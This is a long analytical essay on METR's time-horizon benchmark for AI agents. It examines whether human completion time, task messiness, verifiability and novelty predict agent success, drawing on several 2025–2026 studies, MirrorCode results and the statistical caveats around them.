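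Noise in the recorded task lengths makes it harder to control for length. Suppose that length alone determines success, that a fifth of the variation in recorded log length is error, and that an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.6 with true length. In a regression that includes both recorded length and the irrelevant feature, the feature will appear to have an effect about 17% as large as the true effect of length. This could happen with messiness, since messier tasks tend to be longer.

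### What length leaves over

Human completion time does not fully explain which tasks models succeed on, because models tend to do better or worse than it predicts on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared models in pairs and found that their success rates on individual tasks had an average correlation of 0.71. This is expected, since all models do better on short tasks than on long ones. When they removed the part of the success rates that task length predicts, the average correlation fell to 0.38.

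This calculation uses excess success divided by the predicted success rate. A model that succeeds 12% of the time when the curve predicts 4% scores +2, while one that succeeds 88% of the time when the curve predicts 80% scores +0.1, though both beat the prediction by eight percentage points. The division gives much more weight to tasks that a model was expected to fail. The 0.38 might change if it were calculated from the undivided excess success.

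In the simplest case, where each model's residual is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, a correlation of 0.38 means the shared part makes up 38% of the variance. The rest is either specific to one model or chance variation from having only about eight attempts per model on each task.

Other task features could help explain the residuals that models share, but some of these may come from measurement errors or a poorly fitting curve. If METR recorded a two-hour task as taking eight hours, every model would seem to do better on it than expected. An automatic grader that rejects correct answers would make every model seem to do badly. Models would also share residuals if the S-shaped curve were wrong for all of them at certain task lengths.

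Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, offer another way to see how much is left over. They started from the AI results and asked what these imply about length. They fitted a two-parameter version of the Rasch model:

P(success) = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Each task has its own value of the extra number, a, which sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues fitted this model to results on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, without using any human times. They compared the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks with the logarithms of their human completion times. The relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to a task about 2.26 times as long. This supports METR's decision to measure length in doublings, although the same enormous range of lengths as before raises the R².

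By a rough calculation, timing error could account for between a quarter and a half of the remaining variance. If the tasks were spread evenly over 17 doublings in length, an R² of 0.81 would leave a typical gap of about two doublings, or a factor of four, between a task's recorded length and the length its difficulty implies. METR's noise figures correspond to a typical error of 1.1 doublings for a single timed attempt and 1.5 for a researcher's estimate. The rest of the variance would have to come from errors in the estimated difficulties or from real differences between tasks of the same length.

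Liu and colleagues mainly want to use the line in reverse, to estimate human completion times for benchmarks that nobody has timed. These estimates can make a benchmark's scores easier to understand, but using them as a task feature to predict AI success would be circular, because they are item difficulties converted into time.

### Whose time?

A task doesn't have a single human completion time, because people differ in what they already know. Kwa and colleagues examined this with real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to fix them, then gave some of the same issues to outside contractors and to three AI models from 2024. Maintainers scored the AI models' work from 0 (wrong and in need of a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (ready to use as it is). The experiment covered six tasks, but only four have times for both groups:

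| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of an issue that contained two separate jobs | 5 min | 69 min | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct the weighting in a bootstrap | 20 min | 113 min | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

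The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the contractors' times fit the AI results better. On METR's other tasks, o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Using that horizon and the average slope of 0.6, o1's predicted success rate on these four tasks is about 80% based on the maintainers' times and 33% based on the contractors' times. o1's actual average score was 43%.

Four tasks can't establish much, especially since one of the contractors' times is for work that the maintainers scored 0.25 and wouldn't accept without changes, and another is for a slightly different version of the task. The similarity between contractors and models may also be partly a coincidence. According to Kwa and colleagues, the contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what DVC, a data-management program, was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context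 of the codebase. Contractor time may therefore predict AI success because contractors and models each lacked different things that the maintainers had.

Counting steps might avoid this problem. In *TERMINALWORLD*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 1,530 tasks from recordings developers had shared of their command-line work. They describe a task's complexity by the number of commands in its reference solution, which doesn't depend on anyone's typing speed or familiarity with the project. Eight leading models solved between 49% and 62.5% of the 200 tasks they were tested on.

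The number of commands a task needs doesn't correctly rank the task categories by difficulty for the models. The models solved 78% of the tasks that involve building and testing software, which need 16.7 commands on average, but only 39% of scripting and automation tasks, which need 13.3. These are category averages, so the number of commands might still predict success among tasks of the same kind.

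A person's solution may also be a poor guide to the number of steps an agent will take. The set of commands in an agent's successful attempt typically overlapped with the set in the reference solution by only 21%. In 55% of failed attempts, the agent never tried a specialised tool that the reference solution relied on. In one case, an agent spent 56 rounds trying to build a file in the DjVu document format by hand, although programs that make such files were already installed. The time a person needs for this task also depends heavily on whether they know those programs.

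### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks mostly involve software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same statistical model to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and both measured and estimated human times. The leading AI models at the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, where an agent operates a computer or a website.

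Suppose that a model has a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use. With a slope of 0.6 in both domains, it should succeed on 88% of ten-minute software tasks but only 20% of ten-minute computer-use tasks. Switching from software to computer use would lower its success rate as much as doubling the task length more than five times. The size of this gap is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for computer use and had to assume the slope. Part of the gap may also come from a narrow weakness in clicking accurately. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with how long a task takes a person.

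Where METR had results for separate questions or difficulty levels, it could check whether length predicted success within a benchmark. It considered a time horizon meaningless if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of length. The relationship was strong on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but METR suspected that the longer problems are also harder in other ways. If so, some of the apparent effect of length comes from features that nobody measured. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, length seemed to predict the success of the older GPT-4 Turbo but hardly that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

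Other measures of a task's size did worse than human time. Video length barely predicted whether a model could answer questions about the video. METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 3,000 questions about videos, counting only the segments needed for the answer toward a video's length. The model's success rate fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points each time this length doubled, and the data were consistent with no fall at all. This makes sense, because a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer than one about a short video. The result for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, is more puzzling. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but price had no significant correlation with o1's success, and METR still had no explanation in its January 2026 note.

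### A much flatter relationship in office work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study outside software. It took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept those for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could cut completion time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each about 150 words long. The study gave each example to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and told them to answer in at most 700 words.

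People with at least six months of experience in the occupation then judged the answers, without knowing that AI had written them. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it, and estimated how long the task would take a person. A rating of 7 or more, meaning usable without edits, counted as a success. The final data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples, drawn from 6,648 O*NET tasks. The overall success rate was 60%.

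Success rates were only slightly lower on tasks that take humans longer. A tenfold increase in completion time corresponded to a 0.27 drop in the log-odds of success, or about 6.6 percentage points in the success rate. The drop in log-odds per doubling was 0.08, a third of the minimum slope that METR had set for a meaningful time horizon. At this slope, a model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at 43% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 12% at METR's slope of about 0.6.

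Duration also explains almost none of the variation between individual ratings. The regression's pseudo-R², an analogue of R² for yes-or-no outcomes, is about 0.005. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into ten groups by duration and fitted a line to the groups' average success rates, R² was 0.91. With up to 100 smaller groups, it was 0.37. All three values describe the same relationship with different amounts of averaging.

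The slope varied between job families, the broad groups into which O*NET sorts occupations. It was steepest for personal care and service, at −0.39 per tenfold increase in duration, compared with −0.29 for computer and mathematical work and −0.06 for healthcare practitioners. In 11 of the 22 families, it was not distinguishable from zero. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the slopes "differ sharply", but many of the near-zero estimates are imprecise. In nine of those 11 families, the 95% interval also includes the overall slope of −0.27. Legal work, for example, has only 600 ratings and an interval from about −0.32 to +0.46.

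Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their slope is so much flatter than METR's. O*NET's lack of tasks that take a few seconds explains little of the difference, because when they fitted a curve to METR's data without the shortest tasks, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task durations could also flatten the slope, but in a simulation, flattening it from −1.08 to −0.27 required estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of 5.5. METR's figures for its researchers' estimates imply a typical error of about a factor of two, so the workers would have to be much worse at estimating. Combining different models in one regression doesn't explain the difference, because the curves for individual models were also flat.

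They favour the explanation that METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, while theirs are more open-ended. The format may also matter, because a job that takes a person 20 hours usually involves finding information, dealing with other people and correcting mistakes, and much of that disappears when somebody condenses it into a 150-word prompt with everything needed for the answer. The raters also judged how an answer would be received, while METR mostly used programs to test whether a solution worked. Someone reading a short answer to a very long task could easily miss an error that would have caused trouble later.

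Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, studied tasks that people chose to give an AI. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, it sampled a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records from the API that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The samples date from November 2025 and mostly involve Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude read each one and judged whether the task had succeeded, how long a person would have needed without AI, and how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the request.

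Success also fell with length here, but it dropped to 50% only at about 3.5 hours in the business data and about 19 hours in the app, compared with 2 hours for the same model on METR's tasks. Anthropic points out that people can break a long job into steps and correct Claude along the way, and that they tend to bring tasks they expect to work. Success rates differed little by the schooling required, at 70% for tasks that need less than a high school education and 66% for those that need a college degree.

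One model made all these judgements after reading the conversation, so its length ratings may depend on the outcome. A task that Claude struggled with for many turns may seem longer than the same task solved at once, which would make the relationship between length and success look steeper than it is. Claude might also mistake a confident wrong answer for a success, especially on long or specialised tasks, which would make the relationship look flatter than it is. The first bias could also affect Mertens and colleagues' study, since nearly all the workers estimated the duration after reading the AI answers.

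### Does time still predict success when other features are fixed?

None of these studies fits a model that combines time with ratings of other task features, such as checkability or the knowledge a task requires. METR's model and *BRIDGE* each relate AI results to time alone. When METR's comparison across domains fits a curve within one benchmark, it holds the domain constant, but the tasks still differ in many other ways. Anthropic's summary reports the results for time and schooling separately, so if longer tasks also tend to require more schooling, each result partly reflects the effect of the other feature.

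Mertens and colleagues come closest. After adjusting for the raters' age, education and similar characteristics, they found a slope of −0.24. When they also gave each occupation its own baseline success rate, so that the regression compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope shrank to −0.17. Nearly a third of the apparent effect of duration therefore came from differences between occupations. For example, engineering has longer tasks and lower success rates than office support. The remaining slope is clearly different from zero, but longer tasks within an occupation may also be more specialised or less well defined.

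A regression on all the features would only partly answer the question, because completion time often results from the other features. For example, a task that requires obscure knowledge takes people longer because they have to look things up, so holding time fixed removes part of the effect of knowledge.

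## Do messier tasks fail more often than their length predicts?

The models METR studied in 2025 failed messier tasks more often than the tasks' length predicted. Kwa and colleagues gave each task a messiness score, which counts how many of 16 features of untidy real work the task has. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are out of date. It is also unclear which kinds of mess caused the extra failures.

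Kwa and colleagues got the idea partly from reading 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, where they saw agents struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Two of the tasks that were hardest for models, given the task length, involved guessing a hidden function while probing it sparingly. On another task, agents guessed how a programming interface worked and opened its manual only after they got an error.

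METR also knew that its tasks were less messy than most jobs. A program scores every answer, no task involves working with other autonomous agents, and few involve serious consequences for a single mistake or careful use of a limited resource.

### The 16 factors

Each factor is a yes-or-no question, and the messiness score is the number of yes answers. METR chose factors that it expected to be common in real work and to make tasks harder for AI. Two contractors and a METR researcher rated the tasks. The table shows how the factors apply to the weekly server crash from the first section, assuming that the agent investigates the live server, can undo its own changes, and submits an explanation for an engineer to judge.

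| Group | A task gets a point if... | Server crash |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and irreversible mistakes | success depends more on rationing something that runs out, such as guesses, than on managing time or computing budget | 0 |
| | the agent can't easily get back to the starting point | 0 |
| | a weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of permanently limiting their score in the first half of the task | 0 |
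| Changing environments and other agents | the environment changes in important ways even if the agent does nothing | 1 (traffic rises and falls) |
| | it is hard to tell whether the agent's actions caused an effect | 1 (a week without a crash may be luck) |
| | the agent must coordinate with others, or manage several processes at once, in real time | 0 |
| | an opponent exploits the agent's weaknesses | 0 |
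| Unclear scoring and missing checks | scoring is not fully automatic | 1 (an engineer judges the answer) |
| | an answer could meet the stated conditions but miss the point, and the scoring checks for this | 0 |
| | the instructions leave out scoring details that would affect what the agent should do | 0 |
| | the task gives the agent no way to check its answer | 1 (the next crash may be days away) |
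| Novelty and information seeking | the task represents a real job or comes from one, and nobody has simplified it | 1 |
| | an unusual constraint or property is a major source of difficulty | 0 |
| | the agent must gather information it could not have known in advance | 1 (the evidence is in the logs) |
| | the agent must modify itself, or make a tool or data for its own use | 0 |
| | the agent must make itself better at a wide range of tasks | 0 |
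| **Total** | | **6** |

Six is a high messiness score for METR's tasks. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

Some factors hardly vary among METR's tasks, so the results can't show how much they matter. Human scoring is one, because a program scores every task in the suite. It may matter a lot, since METR says agents' performance drops substantially when people judge their work as a whole.

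### The size of the penalty

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line relating excess success to messiness for the HCAST tasks. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a drop of about 8.1 percentage points in success rate relative to what length predicts (b = −0.081). For two tasks that take people equally long, the fitted line predicts a success rate about 32 percentage points lower for one with a messiness score of 6 than for one with a score of 2. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success (R² = 0.251).

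This result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A rough calculation that treats the 97 HCAST tasks as unrelated gives a 95% interval of 5 to 11 points for the penalty. Tasks in the same family resemble one another, so a more cautious calculation uses the number of families (46) instead, which widens the interval to 4 to 12 points.

One point of messiness lowers the success rate of a model that succeeds half the time by about as much as a 50% increase in task length. With METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling, that increase lowers the rate by about 8 percentage points. METR may adopt a similar conversion. In AXRP's episode 47 (2026), a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein guessed that METR would keep using time horizons but adjust them with weights or multiples for other factors.

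Such a conversion would be risky for tasks much messier than METR's. Writing a research paper would score about 6 to 12 points higher for messiness than the average METR task. At the same rate, it would be as hard for AI as a METR task of average messiness that takes people roughly 9 to 86 times as long. But no task in the data scored above 8, and some of the paper's extra points would come from factors that are rare or absent in METR's tasks.

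### Other explanations for the penalty

Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, and METR had very few tasks that were both short and messy, so its data provide little evidence about whether messiness lowers success rates on short tasks. On longer tasks, the true penalty could be larger than 8.1 points, because residual analysis tends to underestimate the effect of a feature that varies with length.

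An error in the curve that predicts success from length could also distort the estimated penalty for messiness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely rose with length among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of length. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

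METR's curve has difficulty rising steadily with task length across the whole range. If Fithian is right, this curve will tend to overpredict success on the longest tasks, which makes messiness look more harmful. It will also tend to overpredict success on two-minute tasks, but these are mostly clean, so that error makes messiness look less harmful. Repeating the messiness regression with Fithian's curve would show which error has the larger effect.

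Models may also have seen some of the cleaner tasks before. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's method, examines 35 of the 46 HCAST task families and reports that 11 have solutions online and another 10 consist of public problems without public solutions. If tidy, puzzle-like tasks are more likely to be public, models could do better on them because of memory, and the regression would count this as a benefit of tidiness because it includes only length and messiness.

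The choice of factors probably exaggerates the penalty for messiness. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the factors at least partly with the models of the time in mind, picking properties that seemed relevant to model performance and that they expected to make tasks harder. For instance, they included a factor for tasks that provide no way to check an answer because they had seen agents struggle without feedback. A score built this way will fit the failures of those models better than the failures of others, so Kwa and colleagues warn that adjustments based on messiness may work less well for models released long before or after their analysis.

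### One score for 16 different things

Adding up the factors gives them all equal weight. A task with a changing environment, an opponent and a need for real-time coordination scores 3. So does an unsimplified real-life task that requires looking things up and offers no way to check the answer. The regression predicts the same shortfall for both.

A penalty of 8.1 points per factor could come from very different combinations of effects. Every factor might lower the success rate by about 8 points, or half of the messiness points that tasks receive might come from factors that lower it by 16 and the other half from factors that have no effect. Some factors could even help. In one small experiment, o1's success rate rose when scrambled file names made a task messier. Someone who wants to make a task easier for an AI can't tell from the total messiness score which property to change.

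The weights aren't truly equal either, because the factors overlap. A task that allows only a few guesses can receive one point for the limit, another because the agent can't get a used guess back, and a third because it may ruin its chances early on. That is three points for essentially one difficulty, while a task with no answer check receives only one. The 2025 paper reports a coefficient for the total but not for the separate factors.

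### Were models improving more slowly on messy tasks?

Kwa and colleagues found that success rates were lower on messier tasks throughout the period they studied, but they saw no sign of a plateau or of much slower improvement. They split the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and compared success rates over time. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

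METR's forecasts depend more on how fast time horizons grow than on how long they are now. In one example, Kwa and colleagues started from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and assumed that horizons double every 218 days. AI would then reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. If messiness cut every horizon in half, this would take only 0.6 years longer, but if it doubled the doubling time, this would take 4.8 years longer.

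The evidence for similar trends is fairly weak, however, because small subsets of tasks give imprecise trends. METR's researchers explained this in replies to the essay *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, which recalculated METR's trend using only 32 private tasks. One pointed out that using 32 tasks instead of 170 makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide. Dropping the models from before GPT-4 makes them another three times as wide, because it leaves only two of the six years of data.

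Each half in the messiness comparison contains about 52 tasks, and the data start in 2023. By the same arithmetic, the error bars on each half's trend would be roughly five times as wide as those on METR's main trend. The comparison restricted to tasks under an hour uses even fewer tasks, and short messy tasks were especially scarce. A moderate difference in the rate of improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

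Equal gains in percentage points can also correspond to unequal gains in ability. Suppose success rose from 40% to 80% on the cleaner tasks and from 10% to 50% on the messier ones. At METR's average slope, the time horizon would have doubled about 3.0 times on the cleaner tasks and 3.7 times on the messier ones, so progress would have been faster on the messier tasks. If success had instead risen from 55% to 95% on the cleaner tasks and from 30% to 70% on the messier ones, progress would have been slower on the messier tasks. Comparing separate time horizons for the two halves would avoid this problem, but with so few tasks the estimates would be very uncertain.

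### Which half should count as the main result?

Witkin sees a strong case for treating results on the messier half of METR's tasks as the headline finding, because that half is more realistic. No model exceeded a 30% success rate on it, and METR itself describes the messiness factors as capturing differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones. The essay on private tasks raises a similar concern and calls METR's tasks "preternaturally clean".

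The 30% figure does not isolate the effect of mess, because messier tasks are also longer. The 40-point rise on messy tasks under an hour implies that the best models reached at least 40% on those. Either the plot Witkin cites leaves out the newest models, or the 30% ceiling comes mainly from messy tasks that take longer than an hour. Models would have had trouble with many of these longer tasks even without the mess.

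It is also doubtful that the messier half is the more realistic one. Only one of the 16 messiness factors is whether a task comes from real life. Others, such as having to outwit an opponent or improve oneself, would raise the scores of tasks that few office workers ever face. But even METR's messiest tasks score lower than its estimate for a research paper, so the messier half may still be too clean to represent such work. Someone would have to score a sample of real jobs to determine which half is more representative, and Kwa and colleagues offer only the research paper as a comparison.

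METR accepts much of the criticism of the performance levels it measures but defends the trend. Its paper reports much lower performance on messier tasks. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the paper's main authors lists messiness among the method's limits and concedes that the data are insufficient for some analyses of subsets, but stands by the long-run rate of improvement as one of the most important numbers. The note also explains that realistic tasks are hard to build because AI companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, so METR would have to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

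*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* suggests that AI may be not only worse at many real-world tasks but also improving more slowly at them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that trends could be meaningfully slower on the tasks involved in automating software engineers' jobs. METR has found similar trends on benchmarks in other fields, but Witkin, replying to a reader at Transformer, objects that those benchmarks also use unrealistic tasks, often rely on estimated human times, and cover skills that AI companies train for heavily.

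The dispute is partly about how the results will be used. The lower success rate on messy tasks is more relevant to someone deciding whether to give an AI a messy job this month. A forecast of when AI will be able to do such jobs depends instead on how quickly performance is improving, and METR's evidence on that is encouraging but imprecise.

### Newer models

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (2026) tested about 25 factors one at a time, using results from four newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-5.4 rated the tasks. Several of the factors are close to the reverse of METR's, such as whether the agent can easily recover from mistakes and whether it can manage without new ideas. Among the wider set of factors that the author chose in advance, only one was significant in the expected direction after correction for multiple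 tests: whether the agent can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows. It was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

This mostly null result is compatible with the 2025 penalty. The analysis never combined its factors into a messiness score, and the effect of a single factor is much harder to detect than the effect of a sum of 16. For example, if a factor lowers excess success by 8 points, half of 150 tasks have it, and excess success varies by about 30 points from task to task, the analysis would detect the effect only about one time in nine after correcting for 25 tests. However, the result does not support the idea that any one kind of mess has a very large effect on recent models.

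METR has since added less tidy work to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update, includes tasks that are longer and more open-ended than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

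These results suggest that newer models still have trouble when a task calls for judgement and has no automatic check. But two examples are too few to tell whether models do worse than the tasks' length predicts. A task like designing an evaluation also differs from METR's older tasks in several ways at once, since it lacks a clear test of success, requires new ideas and depends on what METR's researchers happen to find useful.

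## Does ease of checking predict success on its own?

A researcher who studied METR's tasks in 2026 found almost no sign that ease of checking explains the success of AI agents beyond what human completion time explains, but the data were too limited to settle the question. Many researchers suspect that it explains much of the remaining success, because agents have finished some very large software projects when they could easily check their own progress.

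### Why checking might help

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that agents do best on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't require ideas that aren't already on the internet. He estimated that agents' 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on such tasks than on METR's tasks, when he had expected it to be only about 4 times longer.

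A factor of 20 is a large difference. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of METR's tasks of a certain length. At METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling, a factor of 20 means it would succeed at 93% of equally long tasks of the kind Greenblatt favours, while a factor of 4 would give 77%.

Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps in two ways. AI companies can train models on tasks that a computer can grade, and an agent that can test its own work can keep improving it. The agent writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats. A bad decision does little harm, because the tests will probably expose it.

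AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" because it determines how much an AI can practise a task during training (quoted in Willison, 2025). To practise, the model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for good ones.

One of these benefits can occur without the other. A company can train a model on a task by grading its answers, even if the model can't check them while it works. Greenblatt suspects that the drop in performance when agents can't check their own answers is much larger than the further drop when graders can't easily check them either. If he is right, a study should rate what the agent can check as well as whether a program can grade the result.

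Novelty is a separate part of the hypothesis. Greenblatt gave an agent two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. He also gave it an AI research problem that was just as easy to check but already well optimised. It made only a few days to just over a week of progress on that problem, mainly because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. This suggests that easy checking is not enough when a task needs new ideas, but the evidence is one person's judgement of three tasks.

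Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, also treats novelty and verifiability as separate dimensions, but assumes that they combine differently. In one version of Liang's mathematical model of how much work people must do when an AI helps them, perfect automatic checks lower human effort from 0.57 to 0.12 units per decision when half of a task's decisions are novel, and from 0.12 to 0.03 when only 5% are. The reduction is five times as large for the more novel task because Liang assumes that an agent with good checks can correct most of its mistakes even on novel decisions. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks that the more a task depends on clever ideas, the less an agent can get done by repeated testing. Liang's numbers are assumptions and concern human effort, so they can't be used to settle this disagreement. A study of success rates could settle it by including checkability, novelty and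 their interaction in one statistical model.

### MirrorCode

Much of the excitement about checkable tasks comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can read the documentation and run the program on any input. To pass, the agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test.

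Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a set of biology tools with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they strictly failed the task, but Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect.

METR's time horizons would have made this result seem unlikely. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* quotes an Epoch AI announcement that the older Claude Opus 4.6 also recreated the program. That model had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. At the average slope, its predicted chance of success is 16% on a task that takes two 40-hour weeks and 3% on one that takes 17 such weeks. However, one impressive result does not establish a high success rate. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with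 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs.

METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's time-horizon tasks because MirrorCode provides a precise, checkable specification, because AI companies already train models on similar tasks, or both. The comparison can't separate these explanations, since the two sets of tasks differ in many ways. A METR employee, replying to a post about a bigger benchmark, describes MirrorCode as less representative of the tasks in METR's existing suite.

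Models may also have relied partly on memory, because the programs are open source and the original code was probably in their training data. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models recreated several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

Agents may also do well on these projects because the work is easy to divide up. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* at LessWrong thinks this is the main reason agents do so well on the longest ones. A program with 40 commands is largely 40 smaller jobs, and an agent can do each one without keeping the whole program in mind. If the commenter is right, agents should do much worse on a project that is just as easy to check but impossible to split up.

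METR's wider experience also fits the checkability hypothesis. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as recreating software, finding security flaws and optimising code, when progress is easy to verify. They are much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. But the two groups of tasks also differ in how much AI companies train for them, how much ordinary programming they involve and whether anyone is trying to defeat the agent.

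### Different kinds of checkability

An agent can know some things about its answer without knowing others. Someone guessing a password learns immediately whether a guess is right, but learns nothing from a wrong guess about what to try next. Someone tuning a program for speed can measure every improvement but may not know when the program is fast enough.

The 2026 analysis of METR's tasks rated several of these properties separately. The table shows how five of them seem to apply to MirrorCode, based on Epoch AI's description.

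| Kind of checkability | What the agent can do | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | See its true score cheaply and as often as it likes | No, because about a third of the tests are hidden |
| Usable proxy | Measure something that closely tracks the score | Yes, it can run the visible tests at any time |
| Known pass or fail | Reliably tell whether its current answer would pass | Not quite, because it could still fail a hidden test |
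| Diagnostic feedback | Find out what is wrong as well as how well it is doing | Yes, it can compare its output with the original program's |
| Small steps | Improve its score a little at a time | Yes on the visible tests, although the official result is all or nothing |

The hidden tests matter most near the end of a project. Suppose 34% of a program's tests are hidden and the agent's version has one remaining bug, which affects a single test. That test has a 34% chance of being hidden, in which case the agent passes every visible test and submits a program that fails. If the bug affects three tests, the chance that all three are hidden is only about 4%. The visible tests are therefore an excellent guide for most of the project, but passing them all doesn't reliably show that the program is finished.

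Tasks can also be hard to check for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares the usual division into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks with expensive checks will probably be automated much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. It is hard to verify that a drug works or that a philosophical argument is sound, but only the drug has an agreed test, a clinical trial, that someone could pay for.

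### Looking for the effect in METR's tasks

The LessWrong analysis that tested around 25 factors is the most direct attempt to find these effects in METR's data. It used GPT-5.4 to rate the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and left out the one-step SWAA tasks, which recent models nearly always solve. GPT-5.4 worked inside each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have. It could read the files, run commands and look for a scoring script, but it had no reference solution. Most ratings were yes or no.

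Besides the kinds of checkability in the table, the factors included whether:

- the task resembles what models train on
- known approaches are enough to solve it
- the agent can easily undo mistakes
- the task divides into much shorter pieces
- several people could work on it at once

Some factors combined others. One applied to a task only if the agent had a usable proxy for the score and needed no novel ideas, which is Greenblatt's hypothesis without the restriction to software engineering. A stricter version added that restriction.

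The author then calculated each model's residual from its time-horizon curve on every task, and averaged the residuals over GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The analysis measured each factor's correlation with these residuals and the difference in average residual between tasks with and without the factor. It also measured how well the factor predicted whether a task was easier or harder than expected, ignoring tasks whose residuals were close to zero.

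To guard against chance findings, the author adjusted the factors, instructions and measures on a small subset of the tasks, then recorded which factors to test before running the full analysis (pre-registration). The author named three factors as the most promising and listed a wider set as worth testing. The author computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap and widened them with a Bonferroni correction.

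The three most promising factors had small effects with wide intervals, and one of the effects was in the wrong direction. In the wider set, only the factor for known approaches was significant in the expected direction after the correction, and only barely, on one measure. No kind of checkability was significant after the correction. Even without the correction, few factors were significant, and some of those had effects in the wrong direction.

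The author called this mostly a null result but still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, even within METR's suite. The author's best guess is that agents do well when a task is close to their training or when they can improve an answer step by step. Because of the result, the author is moderately persuaded that simple, objective properties of tasks don't describe this unevenness well.

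### How much does the null result show?

METR's tasks may be too similar in checkability to show how checkability affects success, a problem statisticians call range restriction. METR scores every task in its suite automatically, which excludes work that only a person can judge. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's benchmark, makes the same complaint about how precisely the tasks are specified. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that agents may be much more capable on tasks with automatic scoring. Such a difference might help explain why developers in a METR experiment worked more slowly with AI on many tasks of about an hour, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour.

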